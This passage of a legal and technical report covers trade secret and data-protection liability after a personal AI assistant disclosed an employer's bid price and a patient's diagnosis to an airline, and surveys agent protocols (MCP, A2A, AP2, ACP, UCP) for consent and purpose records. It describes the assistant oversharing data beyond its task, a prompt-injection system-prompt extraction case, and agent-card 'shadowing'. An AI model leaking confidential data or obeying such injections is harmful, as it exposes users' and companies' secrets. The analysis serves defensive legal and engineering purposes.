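Two of the twelve items in the assistant's message came from the patient's work calendar: the name of her employer's client and the price the employer planned to bid. The employer's own claim over these items comes from trade secret law. Privacy law gives it little help, because the price is not personal data and, if the client is an individual, the rights over the name belong to the client.

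Some information is covered by both data protection and trade secret law. Recital 2 of the Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943*, lists information on customers and suppliers among the commercial data that businesses protect through confidentiality. In a physiotherapy practice's patient list, for example, each patient has data protection rights over their own entry, and the practice may have a trade secret in the whole list. If the practice's agent sent the list to a competitor, the patients could complain to the regulator and the practice could sue, and neither could waive the other's claim.

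### Whether the price and the name qualify

A trade secret must be secret, valuable because it is secret, and reasonably protected, but US and EU law define secrecy in slightly different words. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), excludes information that people who could profit from it generally know or could readily ascertain by proper means. The EU directive excludes information that is generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. Its Recital 14 also excludes trivial information.

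The bid price easily qualifies as a trade secret until the client opens the bids, because a rival who knew it could offer slightly less. After that, it loses most of its value unless it reveals how the employer calculates its margins. The client's name is a harder case. It isn't secret if the employer lists the client on its website, but it could be quite valuable to a competitor if nobody else knows that the client is about to buy something.

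The employer may have to prove that competitors could not easily have found the name themselves. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned a $40 million verdict in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power LLC* (2026) because the trial court had put this burden on the defendant. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Holds DTSA Plaintiffs Must Prove Their Trade Secrets Were Not* describes such proof as an essential element of the owner's claim. The ruling binds federal courts in California and other western states but not in Massachusetts, where a court could still find it persuasive.

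### Whether disclosure to an outside agent ends the secret

In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the US Supreme Court considered data that a pesticide maker had given the government to register its products. The court held that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. But from October 1972 to September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets when they submitted it and guaranteed confidentiality, and the court held that companies could reasonably rely on that guarantee. An owner can therefore disclose a trade secret to an outsider without losing the property right, provided the outsider has a duty of confidence.

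In January 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California became the first court to apply the Monsanto rule to a generative AI service. Rebecca Trinidad had sued OpenAI, alleging that it took "protocols and frameworks" she had developed using ChatGPT. The court's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* explains that she had not alleged taking any measures to keep them secret, and that she had shared them with OpenAI by using its product. Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the output, and that the terms were coercive. The court considered ownership irrelevant to secrecy. It also held that she had consented to the disclosure by accepting the terms, even if that consent was unenforceable as a contract. It dismissed her case with prejudice, so she cannot bring the claim again.

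A month later, a New York court took a similar view of confidentiality in United States v. Heppner, a criminal case. According to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026), the defendant claimed attorney-client privilege for about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. The court rejected the claim, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties.

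IPWatchdog's conclusion seems too broad when it treats sharing a secret with a public AI platform without safeguards as legally equivalent to disclosing it to the world. Trinidad had no lawyer and alleged no precautions, and Heppner was not a trade secrets case. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) offers a narrower interpretation, in which the result depends on how the platform received the information and what its terms let it do.

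Both Trinidad and Heppner had also typed in the information themselves. The employer never gave its bid price to anyone. Its employee connected a calendar to her assistant, and the assistant disclosed the price. IPWatchdog warns that employees who accept consumer terms without authorisation can unknowingly bind their company to let its data be used for training. The employer could answer that its employee had no authority to give away its secrets.

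According to REVERA's *Uploading a Report to an AI Chatbot Counts as Disclosing a Trade*, a Moscow court held in 2026 that a sales director had disclosed a trade secret by processing internal data in a public chatbot, and that this justified her dismissal. The ruling concerned only her breach of duty, which can occur without the company losing its secret.

Under the directive, telling an outsider does not automatically end a trade secret. In the Madrid version, a court would ask whether the price had become generally known or readily accessible to people in the employer's trade. Copies in an airline's log and on two model hosts' servers probably do not meet that test. The answer would change if a host trained a model on the message and the model then repeated the price to a competitor.

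### Whether the employer took reasonable measures

The employer must also show how it protected the price, which is harder because its calendar fed into a private assistant. If it had forbidden such connections and blocked them where it could, one employee's workaround would do little to weaken its case. If it had told staff to connect whatever assistant they liked, the airline's lawyers would argue that it had stopped treating its calendar as confidential.

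Many employers will have a confidentiality clause in the employment contract but no rule about agents. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* reports a federal appeals decision that employees' confidentiality agreements alone may be enough for a claim to survive an early motion to dismiss. The employer would probably need more evidence at trial. National Law Review's *The AI Knows Too Much* (2026) puts the burden of preventing such leaks on employers.

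The most obvious measure is a total ban on AI tools, and Samsung imposed one on a chatbot, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). IPWatchdog considers blanket bans unrealistic because employees will get round them. It instead recommends approved tools that either run on the company's own systems or come with an enterprise licence forbidding the provider to train on the company's data or disclose it. Such a licence resembles a confidentiality agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure. It is unsettled whether a licence is enough by itself. A court would probably also consider which employees had access, what the company's policy allowed and whether staff were trained.

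Letting employees connect an approved agent to company mail should therefore be compatible with reasonable measures. Companies already let outside firms host their email. But the licence binds only the provider, and an agent that writes to other companies can disclose a secret to them. An employer that negotiates excellent terms with the provider but doesn't limit the agent's recipients leaves that risk unaddressed. In *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, written after AI agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, the lawyer Matt Nealon likewise advises companies to examine agents' permissions and technical limits.

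Personal accounts cause another problem when an employee leaves. Troutman Pepper Locke describes a Connecticut suit, West Technology Group v. Sundstrom, against a salesperson whom the company had dismissed. He had recorded confidential meetings with AI transcription software, and he could still get at the information after he left. The patient's employer would be in the same position, because it cannot close her assistant's account.

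### Whether the airline misappropriated a price it never asked for

The airline did nothing to obtain the bid price. The closest recent ruling came on 15 June 2026 in a dispute between xAI and OpenAI. xAI alleged that one of its engineers had revealed its training methods in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. The *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives two reasons for rejecting the claim. First, xAI had not alleged enough to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing trade secrets. Second, "acquisition" under the DTSA requires active conduct, so OpenAI would not have acquired the secrets merely by listening.

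On this reasoning, the airline did not misappropriate the price by receiving it or having it in a log. xAI filed a notice of appeal in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), so the rule on passive receipt may change.

Using the price, however, could be misappropriation. Under the DTSA, a company misappropriates a trade secret if it uses or discloses it without consent when it knows, or has reason to know, that the information is a trade secret and that it learned it "by accident or mistake". This does not apply if the company had materially changed its position before it knew. Suppose the airline also ran a logistics business competing for the same contract. If that business had innocently committed itself to an offer based on the price, it could argue that the employer's warning came too late.

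The employer should therefore write to the airline immediately, identify the price, and explain that it is a trade secret that arrived by mistake. The airline could then no longer claim that it didn't know.

Before such a letter arrives, it may be unclear what the airline knows, since perhaps only its software has read the message. A stray figure in one of thousands of bookings gives the staff no reason to suspect anything. If the airline's agent flags the attachment text as a confidential bid and employees ignore the flag, the airline will find it harder to claim it had no reason to know. The xAI ruling does not address this situation, because the listeners in that case were human engineers.

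The EU directive has no equivalent rule on accidents and mistakes. A recipient acts unlawfully if it knew, or ought to have known, that the secret came directly or indirectly from someone who was disclosing or using it unlawfully. The employer therefore has to identify an earlier breach. The patient's employment contract probably obliges her to keep bids confidential, and she may have breached it by connecting the calendar. If the employer allowed the connection, there may be no breach, and even an airline that knew about the mistake might not be liable. National law may close this gap, because the directive lets member states give more protection.

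The provider has a different problem under the directive, which makes it unlawful to acquire a trade secret through unauthorised access to electronic files. That provision does not mention what the acquirer knew. The provider would reply that the patient authorised the access, but the employer would say that only the employer could authorise it.

| Who | United States | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
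| Patient | Possible breach of her duty to her employer, though she never saw the message | Possible breach of duty; national law may limit an employee's damages if she acted without intent |
| Assistant's provider | Liable for the disclosure if it had reason to know of her duty or of the mistake | May have acquired the price unlawfully if she could not authorise access |
| Airline, before the employer's letter | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |
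| Airline, after the letter | Liable if it uses or discloses the price | Liable if it uses or discloses the price and someone earlier broke a duty |

### Secrets that someone extracts from an agent

The operator of a hostile agent that extracts the bid price is much easier to sue than the airline. The DTSA lists misrepresentation as an improper means, so a fraudster whose agent pretends to represent the client has probably acquired the price improperly. It is less clear whether a competitor may obtain secrets by sending cleverly worded questions to a service that anyone can use.

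A case filed in Massachusetts in February 2025 might have answered this. OpenEvidence, which offers an AI tool for doctors, alleged that its competitor Pathway Medical used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injection attacks to steal its trade secrets. The main target was the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a language model. *Will AI Upend IP?* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) describes one alleged query that began with a drug's side effects, then told the model to ignore that and asked for its system prompt.

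Pathway argued that questioning a model through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, as JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* reports. The DTSA does exclude reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. The defence would be weaker if Pathway had used another person's credentials, because the interface would then have been less public than Pathway claimed. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) uses the case to illustrate how hard it is to protect proprietary information in AI systems.

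No court decided the point. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October 2025, after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in its separate case against Doximity. Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026) reports that those two companies have since settled.

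Trade secret owners can find some support in an older case, Compulife v. Newman. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that using a bot to copy a large part of an insurance quote database could be improper, even though the public could look up each quote. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* discusses the case in relation to companies that harvest a model's answers to train their own models. The same argument could apply to an agent that reconstructs a customer list by asking hundreds of questions, each harmless on its own.

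The reverse engineering defence looks weak for the patient's assistant. A competitor may take apart a product it has bought, but an employer's calendar is not a product, and the assistant had access to it only on its user's behalf.

### What a leak does to each claim

The patient's diagnosis is still health data after the leak, and she can ask every controller that holds it to erase it. The employer's claim is easier to lose. According to Recital 26 of the directive, a holder cannot restore the earlier situation once someone has publicly disclosed a secret, so fast provisional court orders are needed. If the bid price appears in a newspaper, the employer can no longer keep it from competitors, but it can still seek damages from whoever disclosed it unlawfully.

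Even an order against the airline may become pointless, because under recital 27 courts should not enforce an order to protect a secret that has become public for reasons the defendant did not cause. An innocent recipient that later learns the secret was unlawfully disclosed may be able to pay compensation, capped at what a licence would have cost, instead of being subject to an order.

Under the two laws, the patient can also be both the complainant and the accused over the same message. She may complain to the data protection regulator about the disclosure of her diagnosis while her employer sues or disciplines her over the disclosure of the bid.

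### When a person's right to an explanation meets a claimed secret

Companies can also use trade secrets as a reason not to tell people what happened to their data. The CJEU limited this defence in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated the customer's credit too poor. When the customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, the company cited trade secrecy.

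The court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula is not enough. It might, for instance, describe how different data would have changed the result. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

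This is consistent with the directive, since recital 35 leaves people's right of access to their data intact. However, the right to an explanation may not apply in the patient's case, because it covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and choosing what to put in a booking message is probably not one. It would apply more clearly if an insurer's agent refused to cover her because of what her assistant had sent.

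She still has her ordinary right of access, but the secret belongs to a third party, her employer. If she asks the airline for everything it holds about her, her request will cover a log that contains her employer's bid price next to her diagnosis. Under the GDPR, giving someone a copy of their data must not adversely affect the rights of others, and recital 63 mentions trade secrets. The airline can remove the price, which is not her data, but it cannot refuse the whole request because of it. If an individual client asked for access, the client's name would be harder to separate, because the name is the client's own data and the fact of the bid may be the employer's secret.

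### Measures that support a claim

An employer that wants to be able to sue needs evidence that it protected its secrets before any agent disclosed them. Confidentiality terms are the first requirement, because under Monsanto, disclosure to a recipient with no duty of confidence can end the secret. Ropes & Gray recommends terms with AI vendors that cover retention, human review, training and disclosure to subcontractors. Companies whose agents meet at run time often have no contract, so a company could program its agent to send nothing confidential until the other side has accepted such terms.

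Labels should identify the owner and stay attached to the information. In the xAI case, the first slide was marked "confidential material", but the court thought the words might have referred to OpenAI's own recruitment process. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which a report was marked with the name of the biotechnology company Genentech and the words "Internal Only". Keeping a label attached is harder with agents because they extract text. When the assistant copied only the price from the bid document, a warning on the first page would not have reached the airline. The employer would need to label the figure itself or have its software attach the label to anything an agent copies from the file.

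Blocking recipients is more dependable than labelling. The employer could block agents by default from sending bid documents to anyone except its own staff and the client. It could also stop its calendar from feeding into private accounts, which would have prevented this disclosure. Filters on outgoing messages can provide a further check.

Logs help a company prove both what information left and what the company did to prevent it. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* (November 2026) reports a case in which the hospitality platform Dorsia relied on a former engineer's conversations with Claude, alleging that he had planned his move to a competitor on an account the company paid for. The patient's employer has no such access to her private assistant's log, which the provider deletes after 90 days. To have this evidence without storing more personal data than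 necessary, a company can keep a short record of which confidential files an agent opened and where it sent them, and delete the full text sooner.

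## What agent communication standards record about permission and purpose

The assistant's messages to the clinic and the airline followed an agent protocol, a published standard for how agents find, authenticate and message each other or call tools. A protocol defines the fields in a message. If these included the user's permission and the purpose of the disclosure, a reviewer could compare them with the twelve items. Otherwise, evidence of permission and purpose has to come from the companies' own logs and contracts.

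A reviewer can ask five questions about each protocol:

1. Does it prove which organisation the receiving agent acts for?
2. Does it carry the user's permission?
3. Does it state a purpose?
4. Does it limit what the recipient may do with the data, or for how long?
5. Does it leave a record that a company could show to a regulator?

### The main protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as a calendar, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* describes them as complementary, with A2A working across organisational boundaries and MCP reaching internal tools and data sources. The nonprofit Linux Foundation hosts both protocols. It took over A2A from Google, its creator, in June 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025).

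Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main developer kits, and more than 150 organisations support A2A. MCP's current version dates from 28 July 2026. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and had a minor update in May, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). AGNTCY builds identity tools for agents, so it has an interest in pointing out what the protocols lack.

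Neither protocol handles payment. Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), says that payment authorisation runs alongside A2A, not within it. Three newer protocols cover purchases: the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP).

### The booking, message by message

The table shows the patient's booking, which uses MCP for her calendar, A2A for the airline and AP2 for the payment. The field names come from the specifications, but their contents are invented.

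| Step | Protocol and message | Main fields | Contents in this booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MCP tool call | `name`, `arguments`, `clientInfo` | "search_calendar"; the week of the trip; the assistant's name and version |
| 2 | A2A Agent Card | `name`, `provider`, `skills`, `securitySchemes`, `signatures` | The airline's description of its booking agent and how to log in |
| 3 | A2A Message | `messageId`, `role`, `parts` | A request for a flight, in ordinary language |
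| 4 | A2A Task | `id`, `contextId`, `status` | "Input required", with a question about dates and passenger |
| 5 | A2A Message | `taskId`, `parts` | All twelve items in one paragraph of text |
| 6 | AP2 mandates | Cart, price, expiry, signatures | The ticket and the patient's approval of the payment |
| 7 | A2A Artifact | `artifactId`, `parts` | The ticket |

In step 1, the calendar service receives the tool's name and the search terms, but not the reason for the request. The assistant identifies itself by supplying its own name and version number. MCP's July 2026 version also copies the tool's name into the header of the web request, so that gateways can route and authorise requests without reading the request body. Developers can copy a tool's parameters into headers too, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes. Copying a passenger's name this way would expose it to every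 gateway on the route, and gateways often keep logs.

The overview on the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) site requires the host, which here is the assistant, to obtain explicit consent before exposing a user's data to a server, and prohibits it from transmitting that data elsewhere without consent. The second rule prohibits what happened with the bid price, which the assistant read through one connection and sent out through another. But according to the overview, MCP "cannot enforce" these principles at the protocol level, so a provider that ignored them would still produce valid MCP messages. A regulator could nonetheless cite the rules as evidence of what a careful provider knew it should do.

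### What the airline's agent card proves

An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The card can name the organisation behind the agent, but A2A's specification makes that field optional, and whoever writes the card fills it in. The specification also recommends that the assistant check the certificate for the airline's web address. The certificate links the server to the airline's domain, which is reasonable evidence of who runs the server, but it may not identify the legal entity that a reviewer would need to contact.

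The airline may sign its card, which lets the assistant detect any later alteration. Ghumare stresses that a signature does not establish identity, so the provider must separately decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. He describes an attack called shadowing, in which a fraudster copies a trusted card and changes only the address. An assistant that skipped the check would send the patient's details to the fraudster.

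The airline knows even less about the assistant. A2A requires the airline's server to authenticate every request, but the specification handles identity outside the message. The message's `role` field shows only that it came from the client's side. It doesn't identify the patient or establish that she asked for a flight, so the airline has to infer those facts from the login credentials and the text.

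### What a message can and cannot state

A2A's specification uses a flight booking as an example. The client writes "Book me a flight", the agent asks where from and where to, and the client supplies just the two cities. This is a good pattern for data minimisation because the client discloses only what the agent asked for. However, A2A would not have stopped the client from adding a diagnosis, because a message part can hold any text, file, link or structured data.

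The airline could ask for structured data instead. Its card can list the formats each skill accepts but has no standard field for the items a booking needs. The airline would have to explain those in a description or agree on a format separately.

AGNTCY also points out that an A2A message doesn't name the skill the sender wants to use, and a task never declares an intent. The airline's agent has to infer both from the text. By contrast, a call to an MCP tool includes the tool's name, so a company can write a rule about that tool. Software can't reliably enforce a rule such as "booking messages may not contain medical details" on A2A messages, because it must first infer which ones are booking messages.

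A2A does let an agent stop partway through a task and ask for authorisation. If the airline's agent needed permission to pass the wheelchair request to the airport, it could set the task's status to "authorisation required" and explain what it needs. The assistant could then ask the patient. If there were several agents between the airline and the patient, each could pass the question along until it reached her.

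The specification doesn't define what the patient's "yes" would mean. AGNTCY quotes a working draft that leaves the scope, validity and revocation of the permission to the companies involved or to an extension. The draft also forbids agents from assuming that one approval covers later messages in the same task. This sensible default resembles the GDPR's requirement for specific consent, but it leaves it to the airline to record what the patient was asked and what she agreed to.

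### Retention and records

MCP and A2A have no field for an instruction such as "delete this after the flight". MCP has two fields that look similar. One sets how many milliseconds a client may treat certain results as fresh, and the other sets whether shared systems along the way may cache them. Both are meant for efficiency, so a company that deleted its cached copy on time could still keep the data in its own database for years.

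A2A can also prolong the use of data. Its `contextId` groups related tasks into one conversation, and new tasks may inherit information from earlier ones. If the assistant reused the same identifier for a holiday next year, the airline's agent might bring up the wheelchair again. The specification lets agents expire old contexts and recommends that they document any expiry policy.

A task's history may be an incomplete record for a regulator. Under A2A, the agent that handles the task decides which messages to keep, and clients should not rely on finding them later. In this booking, the airline's agent makes that decision, and the specification provides signatures for cards but not for messages. The provider should therefore keep its own copy of what it sent.

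The specification also forbids personal data in logs unless the data is required and properly protected, and it recommends audit trails for sensitive operations. A short record of each disclosure, kept longer than the full message, would serve both aims. Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a copy of the project's guidance for companies, mentions the GDPR and HIPAA and advises against including unnecessarily sensitive information. This is good advice, but a message that ignores it is still valid.

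The July version of MCP reduced the protocol's built-in record-keeping. It removed sessions, so requests no longer share an identifier that groups them, and began to phase out MCP's own logging feature. Developers are expected to use OpenTelemetry instead, a general standard for tracing requests across computer systems. MCP now documents how to attach trace identifiers to each request, which would help a reviewer connect the calendar search to the message that followed. Ghumare warns that the A2A and MCP parts of a task are usually traced separately, and recommends labelling both with the A2A task and context identifiers.

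EU product law may eventually make logs more uniform. Nannini and colleagues list European standards being developed for logging and human oversight under the AI Act, most of which were unpublished working drafts in early 2026. The Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, and an assistant that books flights would probably not count as one.

### Why an access token does not prove consent

MCP and A2A can both use OAuth, a web standard for giving software limited access to an account. When the patient connected her calendar, her browser opened the calendar company's login page, where she approved the connection. The company then issued the assistant an access token, a string of characters that the assistant attaches to every request.

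Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Where developers use it, the client has to name the server it wants to reach, and the token carries a scope such as "files:read". Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a server must reject tokens issued for a different server and must not pass on the tokens it receives. These rules help protect against theft and misuse. A valid token proves that the company's login system allowed this software to use this service, within this scope, for a limited time.

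A token doesn't prove that the person concerned agreed to anything. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connection once, after which employees inherit access with "zero-touch setup". The employer may well have another legal basis for this, but none of those employees made a choice that the token could record. MCP also lets clients act on their own behalf, with no user involved.

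The patient clicked "approve", but her token leaves out most of what a regulator would ask about. It records that the assistant may read her calendar, but not the purpose or the fact that an airline might receive the contents. Valid consent depends on what she was told, and the token doesn't contain the wording of the screen. A provider that wants to rely on her click has to keep its own record of the wording, the time and her answer.

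A token does not prove necessity either, because its scope sets only the most that the software may read. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish the right to access data from the rights to draw inferences, use tools and take actions, and note that access control governs only the first. The assistant was allowed to open the calendar entry that contained the bid price, but it made a mistake in what it did afterwards.

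Scopes can also be very broad. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the company's documentation for A2A messages, lists "cloud-platform", Google's general permission for its cloud services, as an accepted token scope. Scopes also tend to grow, because an MCP client that needs an additional permission is supposed to request it together with the scopes it already requested, so that it keeps the access it needs for other operations. Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that oversees these protocols, presents this as support for long tasks. An assistant can therefore keep a permission long after the task that required it.

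Tokens are still useful as evidence. If the assistant read something outside its scope, the token helps show that the access was unauthorised. In the dispute over the bid price, the token for the work calendar could show whether the patient or her employer's administrator connected the calendar, which matters under the EU's trade secrets directive.

### Signed mandates and shopping protocols

AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, comes closest to recording a person's permission. It uses mandates, digitally signed statements about a purchase. In the version Google first published, a Cart Mandate lists the items, price, merchant and expiry time, and the merchant signs it to guarantee the offer. The patient confirms the cart on her device, and her signature covers both the cart and the payment. A separate Payment Mandate shows the bank and card network that an agent took part.

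If the patient isn't available to confirm, the assistant can use an Intent Mandate that she signed earlier. The mandate describes in ordinary language what she wants to buy, and can restrict the merchants, require a refundable ticket and set an expiry date. The airline could use it to show a court that she authorised a refundable flight to her sister's city before the end of the month.

These signatures make mandates much stronger evidence than an ordinary log, since neither company can alter the terms afterwards without being detected. But the signatures prove only that she approved a purchase, not that she agreed to share her diagnosis.

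Mandates can themselves disclose personal data. The assistant drafts the description in an Intent Mandate and could write "a flight to recover after knee surgery". The patient might sign it without noticing the medical detail, and the airline would then have a good reason to keep the description as proof of the order. A provider should have its assistant describe the flight without giving the reason for it.

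OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched ACP the same month. Its checkout messages have fixed fields for the items, the buyer's name and contact details, and the delivery address. Fixed fields are safer than free text. The protocol was designed for shops, so an airline would need extra fields for passengers.

ACP's payment token carries an allowance that specifies a maximum amount, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. There is also a `reason` field, but its only value in the first version was "one_time". The allowance limits the purpose for which the token can be used, and the payment company can enforce that limit by refusing any other charge. This protects the patient's money but not the rest of her data. No comparable mechanism can stop the airline's computers from reusing her diagnosis.

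Google and several retailers introduced UCP in January 2026. One of its optional extensions lets a shopping agent pass on a buyer's choices about data, as yes-or-no values for analytics, preferences, marketing and the sale of data. Under the specification, the extension communicates consent but does not enforce it, and the business is responsible for legal compliance.

This is the only one of the five protocols with a dedicated field for a person's choices about how her data is used. An airline that received "no" for marketing could hardly claim it didn't know her wishes. A "yes" is weaker evidence, because the field doesn't record who gave the answer, when, or what the person had read. None of the four categories covers health data or a wheelchair request.

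The answers in the table are based on each protocol's specification, using the first published version for the three payment and shopping protocols. Companies can add more through extensions and contracts.

| Protocol | Proves whom the receiving agent acts for? | Carries the user's permission? | States a purpose? | Limits onward use or retention? | Leaves a record for a regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
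| MCP | Partly, through the server's web address | Access only, if the server uses tokens | No | No, only caching hints | Trace identifiers; companies keep their own logs |
| A2A | Partly, through the web address and an optional organisation name | It can ask for permission but does not define the answer | Only if the text mentions one | No | Task history, possibly incomplete |
| AP2 | Yes for the merchant, if the airline trusts and checks its signing key | Yes, for the purchase | Describes the purchase, not the use of data | Limits the purchase only | Signed mandates |
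| ACP | Identifies the merchant for payment | Yes, for a payment up to a set amount | "One-time" payment only | Limits the payment token only | Checkout and payment records |
| UCP | Partly, through the business's web address | Purchase, plus optional choices about data | Four broad categories of use | It can pass on a refusal of marketing or data sales | Checkout records, with signed mandates if it uses AP2 |

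### Delegation and agent identity

Engineers are working on most of these gaps. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published a white paper on identity management for agents. The paper found that existing standards work reasonably well when an agent operates within one organisation's systems, but less well when agents work across organisations or delegate to other agents. One of the main problems it described was agents using a person's login as if they were that person. In that case, the airline's log would record the patient herself instead of software acting for her.

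A token that names both would solve this, and OAuth already has the parts for one. RFC 8693, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a token identify the user and the software acting for her. RFC 9396, from 2023, lets a token list permitted actions, locations and types of data instead of a single broad scope. AGNTCY shows how a company could combine such fields with an A2A task number and a short expiry time.

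In the patient's case, such a token could record that her assistant may request a wheelchair from this airline, for this booking, until the day of the flight. The airline could check the token automatically and keep it as evidence. AGNTCY does not yet issue such tokens, and its example is only an illustration. No A2A extension for declaring an operation has been registered.

AGNTCY does offer an Agent Badge, a signed credential that links an agent to its publisher. A company can verify the badge without having dealt with the publisher before, but must still decide whether to trust the badge's issuer. AGNTCY's access rules can also pause a tool call for a person's approval. The notification shows the calling agent, the agent or service it is calling, and the tool. The patient would learn from it that her assistant was trying to use the airline's booking service, but not that the request contained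 her diagnosis.

Client ID Metadata Documents, an IETF draft, lets software identify itself with a web address that the receiving company can check, so two companies need not register each other's agents in advance. MCP already recommends it. Transaction Tokens, another IETF draft, carry information about a chain of requests within a single organisation's systems.

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a separate system for authorising agents and retrieving identity claims. An April version, *AAuth-Protocol* (IETF, 2026), allows tokens to carry the user's identity and organisation. A superseded draft of the same title (IETF, 2026) has a server record the link between each agent and "its legal person". That record would be useful to a reviewer, because software cannot itself be a controller. But anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and Hardt's June version names no working group and expires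 on 11 December 2026.

DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* proposes using OpenID's digital credentials when an A2A agent asks for authorisation. This could provide a signed record of the patient's permission, but the companies would still have to agree on what the credential covers.

The US standards agency, NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on a concept paper about identifying and authorising agents and auditing what they do. These are plans for developing standards, so companies cannot comply with them yet.

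### Vocabularies for purpose and consent

With better identity information, the airline would know who sent the message, but not why. Two existing vocabularies could supply terms for stating the reason. The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), gives software shared terms for purposes, categories of personal data, legal bases, recipients and storage periods. Any company can use it now, although it is a community group report, not a formal W3C standard.

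ISO/IEC TS 27560, a technical specification published in 2023, sets out what a record of consent should contain. The fields include the privacy notice, the purposes, the types of data, the controller, the recipients, the retention period and the time of each event, including withdrawal. The specification also describes a receipt that the company can give to the person. A technical specification is a step below a full international standard, and filling in all the fields doesn't make consent valid.

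A2A messages can carry such information as extra data under an extension. The assistant could label its message with the purpose "booking a flight", the data categories "identity, travel dates, assistance request" and the instruction "delete after the journey". The airline's agent could then reject a message whose contents didn't match the label. For example, a simple check would have a good chance of catching a diagnosis in the text that the label didn't list.

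A label offers limited protection because the language model that added the diagnosis could also add "health" to the list of categories. It would be safer for the provider to set the permitted categories outside the model for each type of task. AGNTCY proposes a similar rule for declared operations, where a declaration can only narrow what the sender may do. Deletion by the stated date would still depend on the airline's cooperation.

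| Proposal or standard | What it could add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 and RFC 9396 | The user, the acting software and detailed permissions | Adopted IETF standards |
| Client ID Metadata Documents | Checkable identity for software without prior registration | IETF draft that MCP recommends |
| Transaction Tokens | Information about a chain of requests | IETF draft |
| AAuth | A link between agents, users and organisations | Individual draft |
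| AGNTCY Agent Badge | A signed link between an agent and its publisher | Available |
| AGNTCY task-bound permission | Permission limited to one task | Illustration only |
| OpenID Foundation white paper | Analysis of gaps in delegation | Not a standard |
| NIST initiative | Future work on identity and authorisation | Programme, not a standard |
| Data Privacy Vocabulary | Standard terms for purposes and data | Published by a community group |
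| ISO/IEC TS 27560 | A structure for consent records | Published technical specification |

A provider that wants to act now could use the two adopted OAuth standards to record permission and the DPV to record purpose, and agree on this combination with the airlines it deals with most. That won't help when its assistant deals with an airline outside the agreement. The industry needs a common extension for those cases, and whoever writes it will have to consider their own legal position.

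### Can whoever sets the rules be a controller?

The CJEU dealt with this question in IAB Europe (C-604/22) in March 2024. IAB Europe, an association of online advertising companies, had created the Transparency and Consent Framework. When people answered a cookie banner, software following the framework encoded their preferences in a short text called the TC String and shared it with advertising companies. Belgium's data protection authority considered IAB Europe a joint controller and fined it €250,000, but IAB Europe replied that it had only written a standard.

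The court held that the TC String is personal data where someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. IAB Europe could not make that link alone, but its members had to give it the necessary information on request. The court also held that IAB Europe could be a joint controller without direct access to the data, because it influenced the processing for its own purposes and determined the purposes and means jointly with its members.

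Several facts supported that view. Members had to accept the framework's rules, and IAB Europe could suspend those that broke them. The framework's specifications determined in detail how companies collected preferences, what the string contained, and how companies stored and shared it. The framework also served IAB Europe's interest in making advertising space easier to trade. In May 2025 a Brussels court confirmed that IAB Europe was a joint controller for the recording of preferences in the string.

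However, the CJEU held that IAB Europe is not automatically a controller for what advertisers later do with people's data based on those preferences. That would require evidence that it also influenced the purposes and means of the later processing.

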